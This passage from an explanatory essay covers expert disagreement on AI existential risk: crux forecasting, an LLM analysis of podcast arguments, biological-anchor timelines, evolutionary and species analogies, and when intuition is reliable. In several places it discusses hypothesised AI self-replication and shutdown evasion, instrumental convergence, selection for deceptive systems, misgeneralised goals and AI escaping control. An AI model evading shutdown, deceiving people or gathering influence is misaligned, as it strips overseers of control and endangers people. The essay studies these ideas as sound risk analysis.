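For each question, a participant estimated how likely the event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers then worked out the participant's estimate for the case where the event does not happen. They could do this because a consistent person's current estimate is the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is:

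P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Suppose a person thinks the catastrophe (U) has a 25% chance of happening and the crux event (C) has a 20% chance. If the crux event happens, the person's estimate of the catastrophe falls to 6.2%, and if it does not, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two estimates average to the original 25%, since 0.20 × 6.2% is 1.24% and 0.80 × 29.7% is 23.76%.

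A good crux has to be both reasonably likely and important if it happens. The researchers combined these qualities in a measure called value of information:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D measures how far a new estimate p is from an old estimate q, and is zero if the two are the same. Because D uses logarithms, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than it would on an ordinary percentage scale, which matters for people whose estimates are very low.

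With logarithms to base 10, D in the example is about 0.054 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't, which gives a value of information of about 0.013. An infallible oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe was coming would be worth 0.244 to someone who put its probability at 25%. The crux is therefore worth about 5% as much as the oracle, which is typical of the best questions the project found. The median value of each person's most informative question was 5.3% of the oracle's value for the concerned and 9.5% for the sceptics.

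Six questions had no value for the median person on either side. They included whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release. The table below shows some questions that mattered more, with each group's median answers. The starting medians were 25% for the concerned and 0.1% for the sceptics.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: chance of catastrophe if so | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: chance of catastrophe if so |
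|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
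| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |

In every row, the two medians would still differ by a factor of at least 20 after the event. A theoretical solution to alignment would remove most of the concerned group's worry but would not change the median sceptic's estimate. The sceptics were waiting for demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, such as an AI interfering in an election on its own initiative, and for signs that a technology able to kill everyone was on the way.

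### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much each question would be expected to narrow the disagreement between every possible pairing of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best shared crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would find, by the end of 2030, that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. The middle pair on this measure were two participants whom the researchers call Blake and Yael.

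| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. The researchers combined these forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds, 0.176 and 0.460, which is 0.285, or a probability of about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by 22% and 78% gives an expected gap of 21.7 points. The report gives 21.48, which is 22.7 reduced by 5.35%, the fall in disagreement on the project's logarithmic scale. By either calculation, the best question in the project would narrow the gap by only about one point.

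Much of the reason is arithmetic. Yael's two possible future estimates, weighted by the odds Yael gives the finding, must average 22.9%, and Blake's, weighted by Blake's odds, must average 0.20%. If the two agreed on how likely the finding was, their average gap afterwards would be the same as it is now. The expected gap shrinks only because it is calculated with a 22% chance of the finding, which is lower than Yael's 31.5% and so makes the reassuring outcome more likely than Yael thinks. The narrowing comes almost entirely from Yael becoming less worried if nothing is found. If the finding does arrive, the two end up further apart in percentage points.

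For an event to be a strong shared crux, people must disagree about whether it will happen but agree about what it would mean. In the researchers' hypothetical example, Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would raise their estimates to about 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. By 2030 they would nearly agree about extinction, whether or not the growth happened.

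Unlike Alice and Bob, the real participants disagreed about what rapid economic growth would mean as well as how likely it was. Asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, the concerned group gave a median forecast of 43% and the sceptics 2%, and the two groups' ranges did not overlap. Ten people thought such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, because AI would have become so powerful, and eight thought it would make one less likely, because people would evidently have AI under control. Learning the answer would be expected to push the middle pair further apart. Karger and colleagues' economists similarly disagreed much more about the effects of AI progress than about the progress itself.

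A better crux could still exist. For one pair, answering the question about METR would remove 23% of the disagreement. Several surprising events together could also narrow the gap more than any one of them, but the participants never said how they would react to such a combination. With 11 people on each side, chance accounts for much of the ranking of the questions.

People may also be bad at predicting their own reactions. One question was about two AI-caused disasters within three years, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage and the second ten times as bad. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said these disasters would raise the chance of existential catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour, the median answer was 17%, lower than the group's starting estimate. Concerned participants often said new AI policies would not change their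 estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers had begun to pay attention.

### The next thousand years

The third explanation was about the longer term, where the two sides agreed on more than their headline numbers suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned participants' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of them answered "never".

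Sceptics gave several reasons for this delay. The last few per cent of tasks might need humans for a long time, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag behind software, and an AI without physical abilities would struggle to gain power over physical resources. People might also choose not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic put the chance of either happening at about 20%, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

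At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI over a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
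| Not within a thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The report's comparison of 40% for the concerned with 30% for the sceptics comes from the last row. (The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because its figures are medians.) The concerned expect the danger to arrive this century if it arrives at all, while the sceptics spread the risk over the whole millennium.

The near-agreement comes more from widening the set of outcomes than from lengthening the period. The groups' final medians for existential catastrophe by 2100 differ by a factor of about 170. For the wider set of outcomes, they differ by a factor of less than five by 2100 and 1.3 over a thousand years. Sceptics gave a higher median probability than concerned participants (4% against 2%) that misuse of AI would cause a collapse in well-being this century. But their median for AI intentionally wiping out humanity by 2100 was 0.02%,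 compared with 12% among concerned participants.

These numbers are easy to attach to the wrong people. 80,000 Hours' newsletter summary *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* lists the sceptics' 30% beside the tournament superforecasters' 0.38%. The 30% comes from 11 selected sceptics and covers harms over a thousand years, including ones that kill no one, while the 0.38% covers only extinction this century.

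These people were sceptical about extinction by 2100 but still took AI risk seriously. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die.

### Different ideas of what counts as evidence

The remaining explanation is a difference in outlook. Both groups accepted that a long chain of specific events is unlikely, but sceptics argued that catastrophe needs many things to go wrong, while the concerned argued that survival needs many things to go right. Suppose the chain has five steps, each with a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, so that the whole chain has about a 3% chance. A sceptic who applies this to catastrophe gets a risk of 3%, and a concerned person who applies it to survival gets a risk of 97%. The multiplication is correct in both cases, so the dispute is about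 which outcome depends on every step.

The groups also started from different assumptions. Sceptics tended to think that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants tended to think that a more intelligent species often drives others to extinction. The concerned participants were willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, but sceptics had seen many such arguments fail. One sceptic cited the Y2K bug, a computer fault that some people feared would cause chaos in 2000.

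Rosenberg and colleagues drew this explanation from what participants wrote and said, and did not measure anyone's outlook separately, so it is less well tested than the others. The tournament offers some indirect support, because its experts gave higher probabilities than its superforecasters to every extinction risk, including nuclear and biological ones, which suggests a general difference in outlook. But the difference was much larger for AI, so a general outlook cannot fully explain the disagreement there. The researchers suggest running a similar project on another disputed subject to see whether the same pattern appears.

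### The arguments on one podcast

Adversarial collaborations take months and need willing participants. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) instead looked for the sources of disagreement in what people had already said in public. They used nearly every episode from 2018 to March 2026 of Lex Fridman's podcast, a series of long interviews, many about technology.

Two language models independently broke down each guest's remarks about AI's risks into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement, and filled in premises that guests had left unstated. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones by other people, and judged that the conclusions contradicted each other in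 82% of the 9,182 pairs. In these pairs they looked for the premises that clashed. A clash counts as a root disagreement if it would remain after the two people had settled all the others.

One pair was LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose p(doom) figures are at opposite ends of the range. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable, but the models found seven disagreements between them and traced these to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the usual pattern of inventing countermeasures applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

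| Type of premise | Share of premises (the baseline) | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The baseline is needed because guests state many more facts than forecasts. If clashes fell on premises at random, 38.6% of them would be about facts. In reality only about half that share were, while forecasts caused more than twice their share. (Definitions make up the small remainder.)

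The figure for facts is low partly because people often begin an argument with facts that nobody disputes, which add to the baseline without causing clashes. Even so, nearly one in five root disagreements was about a present or past fact, and better information could in principle settle those.

The low figure for values needs more caution. The models did not count differences of emphasis as disagreements, so two guests who agreed about the risk but disagreed about how much priority it deserves would not count as disagreeing. Guests also left 42.5% of all value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. The method can find disputes over values, however, since it attributed about a third of the disagreement over AI companionship to them.

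Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent support for the view that moral conflict is not the main cause of the disagreement. But its participants were estimating the probability of a defined event, so their values had little opportunity to affect their answers. The podcast analysis also can't test Rosenberg and colleagues' idea about outlook, because it has no separate category for disputes over what counts as good evidence.

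Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. They did not check how the models had sorted the disagreements. The first two models found the same clash in about 74% of cases, and in those cases they classified it the same way about 85% of the time. The source is a bigger limitation, because one host chose all the guests. The method can also pair an argument from 2018 with one from 2026, although AI changed greatly between those years. The percentages describe public arguments on this podcast, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them.

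### Why so few people changed their minds

One charitable explanation for the stalemate in 2023 is that people reasonably changed their estimates only slightly because the debate gave them very little new evidence. They heard arguments and read comments but learned few new facts about what AI would do, and many described their own estimates as speculative.

This is only a partial defence, because disagreement is evidence. Someone who thinks an opponent is equally well informed and has equally good judgement should move some way towards the opponent's view. Hinton does this in his considered estimate of the risk. One sceptic in the project also doubled an estimate because most people's were higher, though only to 0.02%. Most participants didn't adjust their estimates in this way, so they presumably thought the other side had worse judgement.

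The answers to the crux questions support this. Of the questions due to resolve by 2030, each group found it most informative to ask whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would not change their view at all if leading alignment researchers became much less worried. The concerned group would learn something if superforecasters became more worried, but much less than if alignment researchers became less worried.

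Loyalty to one's peers would produce this pattern, and so would trust in their reasoning. If people whose judgement you respect change their minds, they have probably seen something important. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, but their data cannot distinguish between the two. An experiment could test this by showing people the same new evidence and telling only some of them how their own side had reacted to it.

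The researchers also made agreement less likely by choosing people for their strong disagreement, so the project shows little about how debate affects someone undecided. Many of the concerned participants came through one foundation's network and may have shared colleagues, reading and assumptions, so the group's eleven opinions may be much less independent than those of eleven strangers.

The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than arguments would. Much more evidence about AI's abilities and behaviour has appeared since the debate took place in spring 2023. Asking the same 22 people the same question again would show whether they have changed their minds in the way they predicted.

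## Arguments from brains, evolution and earlier technologies

Several of the assumptions that the two sides disagreed about in 2023 rest on analogies. These include assumptions about how fast the world changes and what more intelligent species do to others. Nobody has observed an AI that outperforms people at everything, so both sides reason from brains, animals and machines they already know.

An analogy is good evidence if the two things are alike in the features that produce the outcome. Rats are a useful guide to whether a chemical will poison people if both species break it down in the same way. Other differences, such as rats having tails, don't matter. *Biological Anchors* (2022), a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a comic example of a bad analogy. A Victorian scientist notices that the Moon travels through space, estimates its diameter, and concludes that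 people will reach space once they can build ships that big. The analogy fails because the Moon's size is not why it travels through space.

### The brain as a yardstick

The most detailed analogy in the debate compares training an AI with making a human mind. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her technical advisers included Amodei and Christiano, but the conclusions were her own.

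Nobody knew how much computation such training would need, so Cotra looked for biological quantities that might be similar, and called them anchors. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. One anchor is the computation a brain does while a child grows into a fully productive adult, which Cotra takes to be about 32 years, or a billion seconds:

10¹⁵ operations per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

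Another anchor is the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, about 600 million years ago. Cotra treats the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm, with 10²¹ of them alive at any time and each performing 10⁴ operations per second. Together they perform 10²⁵ per second:

10²⁵ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations

Both calculations are correct, although 600 million years is closer to 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which would double the second result. That hardly matters when the anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷.

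The anchors are so far apart because they assume different things about what AI developers have to reproduce. The lifetime anchor applies if developers can build something that learns as efficiently as a child, and the evolution anchor applies if they first have to repeat the search that produced a brain able to learn like that. Cotra doubted both. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading without becoming transformative, so she raised the lifetime estimate to 10²⁷. She raised it again, to 10²⁸, when she largely ruled out amounts of computation that companies could already afford.

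Cotra gave more weight to anchors based on neural networks. These assume a model that does about ten times as much computation per second as a brain and needs as much training data as the networks of 2020 would at that size. The computation needed to train it then depends heavily on the "horizon", roughly how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. Her short horizon has a median of 32 seconds and her long one a median of a year, a difference that alone means each training example takes about a million times as much computation.

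| Anchor | Cotra's weight | Median operations needed, with 2020 methods | Year reached at 3.6× growth a year | Year reached at 10.7× growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, adjusted | 5% | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
| Human genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 2039 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
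| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

(The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.)

The years in the table are rough estimates that start from the largest training runs of 2020, which used about 10²³ operations, and assume that effective computation grows 3.6-fold every year. Effective computation is the amount developers can afford multiplied by the gains from better methods. At this rate, each extra factor of ten in the computation required delays the date by 1.8 years, so the evolution anchor falls about 31 years after the unadjusted lifetime anchor. Cotra's own dates for the most demanding anchors were later, because she did not expect spending on AI to outgrow the economy forever. Overall, she gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

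The rest of the model also leaves much to judgement. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares three versions of the forecast that Cotra published. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 is 2% in the conservative version, 18% in the best guess and 45% in the aggressive one.

### What went wrong with the forecast

Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, and even that now looks late to many forecasters. In a 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander traces most of the error to her forecast of growth in effective computation, which has nothing to do with biology. Her assumptions implied 3.6-fold growth each year, but the real figure was 10.7-fold. She predicted the boom in data-centre spending fairly well, but she expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and they made it about 200% more efficient.

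Cotra's figure came mainly from a study of image-recognition systems, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. She had acknowledged spending less time on this than on any other main part of the model. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its estimate for human-level AI moved to 2030.

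The choice of anchors mattered much less in the end. The extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. The corrected model matches what many people currently expect, but this doesn't show that the anchor is correct, because transformative AI has not arrived and nobody knows how much computation it takes.

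Training runs so far can test only the lowest anchor, the lifetime anchor. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, the largest known run was for xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Newer models may have used more, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026) finds that training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4's run used 500 times the computation of a human lifetime. If methods became three times as efficient each year for five years, the run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 methods. That is above Cotra's adjusted lifetime figure, but about a hundredth of her short-horizon figure and about a trillionth of the evolution anchor. AI has not yet had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's, so the lifetime anchor looks too low, as Cotra suspected.

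### Whether computation is the right thing to compare

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, thinks the method is unsound. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once computers have a 20-watt power supply, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation only seems more reasonable because we know less about how brains compute.

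Yudkowsky also describes an earlier forecast that failed. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, bringing strong AI. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008 without producing strong AI. Yudkowsky's explanation is that Moravec could extrapolate only the available computation, while the date also depends on how much people know about building minds and how much computation a given level of knowledge requires.

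Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when it commissioned Cotra's report, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Yudkowsky had mistaken the report's purpose. Karnofsky treats its estimate as a soft upper bound. If developers could build transformative AI by brute force in a certain year, they will probably have built it by then, either that way or by a more efficient method. An upper bound requires less similarity between AI and brains than a point estimate does, so the two can use computation very differently as long as the AI doesn't need far more. The evolution anchor makes most sense as an upper bound. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky calls it very conservative because machine learning makes progress much faster than natural selection.

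Yudkowsky replied that the bound holds only if the brute-force method works at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off at about the ability he imagined GPT-4 would have. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, which counts against him, but developers also changed how they train and run them, so nobody has tested his exact claim. Astral Codex Ten judges that the fundamental change of method he expected has not happened. But the forecast was too late, as Yudkowsky had said, partly because people kept finding ways to get more from each operation.

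The brain analogy is therefore useful as a loose limit on how hard the problem is, but not for predicting the year it will be solved. It also provides no evidence about whether the resulting AI would be dangerous.

### More intelligent species

People who expect danger often point to what humans did to other animals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas and humans share ancestors, but humans became more intelligent, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide. Hinton similarly says that less intelligent beings very rarely control more intelligent ones. His main exception is a baby, which has a good deal of control over its mother.

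This argument doesn't require AI to hate anyone. People mostly harmed gorillas by clearing forests for farms and timber. This happened because humans were much better at planning and cooperating, wanted the same land, and had goals that gorillas had no part in shaping. A very capable AI could share the first of these features, but people dispute whether it would share the other two.

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Animals fight for survival and status because natural selection favoured ancestors that did, whereas AI has no such ancestors and its designers choose what to train it for. On this view, dogs are a better comparison for AI than gorillas, because people bred dogs to be friendly and obedient. But dogs never became more intelligent than their breeders, so they can't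 show whether the method would work on something more intelligent than the people using it.

The best reply to LeCun and Zador is instrumental convergence, the idea that a system trying to finish almost any long task has a reason to avoid being shut down, even without an evolved survival instinct. This reply applies only to an AI that pursues long-term goals of its own, which people who see AI as a controllable tool don't expect.

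Dan Hendrycks gives another reply in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that companies select among AI systems by copying and extending those that do best in the market and abandoning the rest. If systems that deceive people or gather influence bring in more business, those traits could spread without anyone choosing them. Companies can also select against such traits when they notice them, so the argument depends on how well companies test their systems and how much competition rushes them.

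The species analogy is a good reason to ask who would be in control. But it is poor evidence for any particular probability, because none of the past cases it draws on involved a weaker side that designed the stronger one.

### What evolution selected for

Another argument treats evolution as a training process. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, uses human evolution as an example when explaining how a trained system might acquire goals that differ from its training objective. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the analogy central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

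Natural selection acts on results and cannot give a mind a goal directly. It kept ancestors with drives, such as a taste for sugar and a desire for sex, that happened to lead to more descendants in their surroundings. When the surroundings changed, the drives remained but no longer had the same results. AI training also rewards results, so it could produce drives that match the developers' intentions during training and depart from them later.

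Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose reject the comparison with evolution in *AI is easy to control* (2023). Evolution could change only genes, and each brain then learned over its own lifetime. Training adjusts the connections inside an AI directly, and developers can inspect the system, change the data and train it again. Pope and Belrose think AI training is more like the way a brain's reward system shapes a growing child, which gives nearly everyone some affection for family and friends.

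This is a strong objection to treating the human case as a forecast. The underlying problem remains, because developers still judge an AI largely by what it does, and more than one set of drives can produce the same good behaviour in training. Evolution shows that selecting for results can produce a mind with goals other than those results, but it is a single example from a much cruder process than AI training, so it can't show how often that happens.

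Yudkowsky can consistently reject evolution as a guide to how much computation AI will need and accept it as a guide to AI's goals, because the two arguments rely on different similarities between evolution and AI development. The computation estimate assumes that AI developers are about as inefficient as evolution, which they clearly aren't. The argument about goals assumes only that both processes select for results.

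### Electricity and other earlier technologies

Sceptics more often compare AI with machines than with minds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare it with electricity, and they don't use "normal" to mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, making useful products, and the slow process of people and organisations adopting those products and changing how they work.

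Electric power shows why that last process takes so long. At first, factory owners replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades for similar reasons, especially in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous. Such slow adoption would give people time to notice and respond to problems.

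The delay happened because people had to do all the adapting, which may not be true of AI. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, train the staff or invent a better motor, whereas an AI agent can already write the software that connects it to a company's systems, and AI increasingly helps to build its successors. This is the strongest reply to the analogy, but it applies more to some tasks than to others. AI can't shorten a clinical trial that must follow patients for five years, or make a regulator trust it.

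The analogy is also weak as an argument about catastrophe. Slow adoption limits how fast AI changes the economy, but an AI could do damage from inside the company that built it, before any hospital or factory uses it. The attack on Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own tests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that a capable system gains power only if people give it access and fail to keep control. That argument is about security and oversight, and the history of electricity neither supports nor undermines it.

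In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and others who had published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself and escapes control. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", roughly, AI that can do everything people can do. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread soon. They still disagreed about whether that would happen within a few years. So even Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply the electricity analogy to every possible AI, and sceptics can't use it to show that strong AGI is far away.

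### Two mistakes in comparing AI with people

Both sides also compare AI with humans, and these comparisons can go wrong in two opposite ways. One is to attribute human qualities to a system because of how it behaves or what people call it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warned against this in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She borrowed the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who in 1976 criticised colleagues for giving parts of their programs names such as "understand". Benchmarks can have the same problem. When systems beat the human score on a question-answering test, news outlets announced that computers read better than people, although the test only required them to find answers in a short passage.

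The opposite mistake is to deny that a system has an ability because it doesn't exercise it the way humans do. In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner described a related error in animal research, which he named "anthropofabulation". Researchers compare an animal with an idealised human who reasons flawlessly, so the animal fails a standard that people don't meet either. Real people often solve the same task with simple cues and habits.

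Karnofsky makes a similar point about the claim that AI only recognises patterns and doesn't "truly understand". He notes that people's reasoning often breaks down in unfamiliar situations too, and that critics who make this claim have not reliably predicted which tasks would be difficult for AI. Critics therefore need to name a task that a system without understanding would fail, though this doesn't prove that AI understands anything.

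In their work on "anthropocentric bias" in judging language models, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf distinguish two forms of the mistake. Sometimes a tester takes a failure as proof that the ability is missing, when the model failed for an unrelated reason. A model may answer poorly when asked outright whether sentences are grammatical, yet consistently assign higher probability to the grammatical ones. At other times a tester dismisses a success because the model didn't use the method a human would. A different method may fail in different places, but that is a reason to test the model on more varied cases rather than dismiss the success. Experiments on how well people predict AI's performance show whether these mistakes affect real judgements.

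People on each side are prone to both mistakes. Concerned people make Mitchell's mistake when they assume that AI will crave power as a dictator does, and sceptics make it when they trust a system because it sounds kind. Someone who says AI can't deceive people because it has no conscious intentions makes the opposite mistake, because a system that reliably causes false beliefs in order to complete a task is dangerous whether or not it has an inner life.

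### Whether the words change people's minds

If analogies and human-like language distort people's views of AI, changing the language should change the views. The evidence so far comes from the American public. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked roughly 12,000 people between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like…". They grouped the answers into 20 common metaphors, such as a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. They scored how human-like each metaphor was by having a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it".

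The metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer over the period. Together, the common metaphors and their scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence accounted for about 21% of the variation in how much people trusted AI. But this doesn't show that metaphors create trust, since someone may call AI a friend because they already trust it.

In an experiment reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 718 people read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy. Half the texts used human-like wording and half did not. For example, the human-like version said nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. Participants answered questions about AI before and after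 reading.

The researchers compared the results using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. For both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the evidence was weaker. It favoured little or no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five (including fear of losing control) and weakly suggested an effect on one. Human-like wording therefore seems to have little effect in one sitting, though years of it might have more. Metaphors do sometimes influence opinion, and Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who read crime described as a "virus" were more likely to favour rehabilitation than those who read it described as a "beast".

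A further 97 people in the study by Hou and colleagues read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also lost confidence in safety testing, but that result is less secure because the questions before and after reading were different and the researchers did not compare the change with that among people who had read the neutral texts. The evidence was too weak to show whether the warnings had changed readers' views on whether humans might lose control of AI, the subject closest to the experts' dispute.

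## When intuition and probability estimates can be trusted

Many participants in the 2023 debate called their estimates speculative, yet few changed them much. Such estimates draw partly on intuition and partly on explicit argument, which can go wrong in different ways.

### Two conditions for reliable intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein began with opposite experiences of expert intuition. Klein studied fire commanders, who often made good decisions under pressure after considering only one option. Kahneman, as a psychologist in the Israeli army, interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing. The two compared their evidence in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) and were surprised to find that they mostly agreed.

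Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition. An experienced nurse may sense that a newborn has a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back, because the baby shows signs the nurse has seen before, even if the nurse can't name them. Developing this kind of intuition requires a regular environment, in which certain signs reliably go with certain outcomes, and enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs. The environment can still involve luck. Poker players can develop good intuition because good bets pay off over many hands. Stock pickers mostly can't, because any public sign that a share will rise has already raised its price.

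People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he gave them the disease he had predicted.

Confidence doesn't show whether an intuition is sound. People feel confident when their information fits together well, even if the information is weak. They also carry confidence from tasks they have mastered into related tasks they haven't. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will prosper but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

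A programmer who judges whether AI-written code works is in a fairly good position by these standards. Running the code shows within seconds whether it works, and the programmer can repeat this thousands of times. But the feedback covers only what the programmer checks. A security flaw may stay hidden for years, so someone can learn to spot code that will crash without learning to spot code that is unsafe. Each new model may also make different mistakes from the last, which would make some old warning signs useless.

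Predicting what next year's model will do is harder. Some things are regular, such as the growth in training computation, but feedback is slow. Someone who has made one prediction a year since GPT-3 appeared in 2020 has had about six results to learn from, while a chess master learns to recognise at least 50,000 patterns. Extending a measured trend by a fixed rule might therefore beat an expert's intuition about the next model. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared expert judgement with formulas and other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in eight. Their advantage came largely from treating the same facts the same way every time. A fixed rule would fail if conditions changed, though, and many of the concerned expect AI-driven research to change them.

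Intuitions about whether AI will end humanity fail both conditions. Kahneman and Klein think that even ordinary long-term political forecasts have almost no valid signs to rely on, and there are fewer precedents for AI that surpasses humans. Nobody has practised judging whether AI will end humanity or received feedback on that judgement, and years of building AI don't fix this because building AI is a different task. These problems apply equally to a researcher's dread and a sceptic's feeling that the idea is silly.

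A lack of experience with similar events doesn't count against explicit arguments, which other people can check step by step. Astronomers can work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth without having seen one destroy a city. For AI, people have tried both to reason from similar past cases and to work through the details of AI itself.

### Which past cases to count

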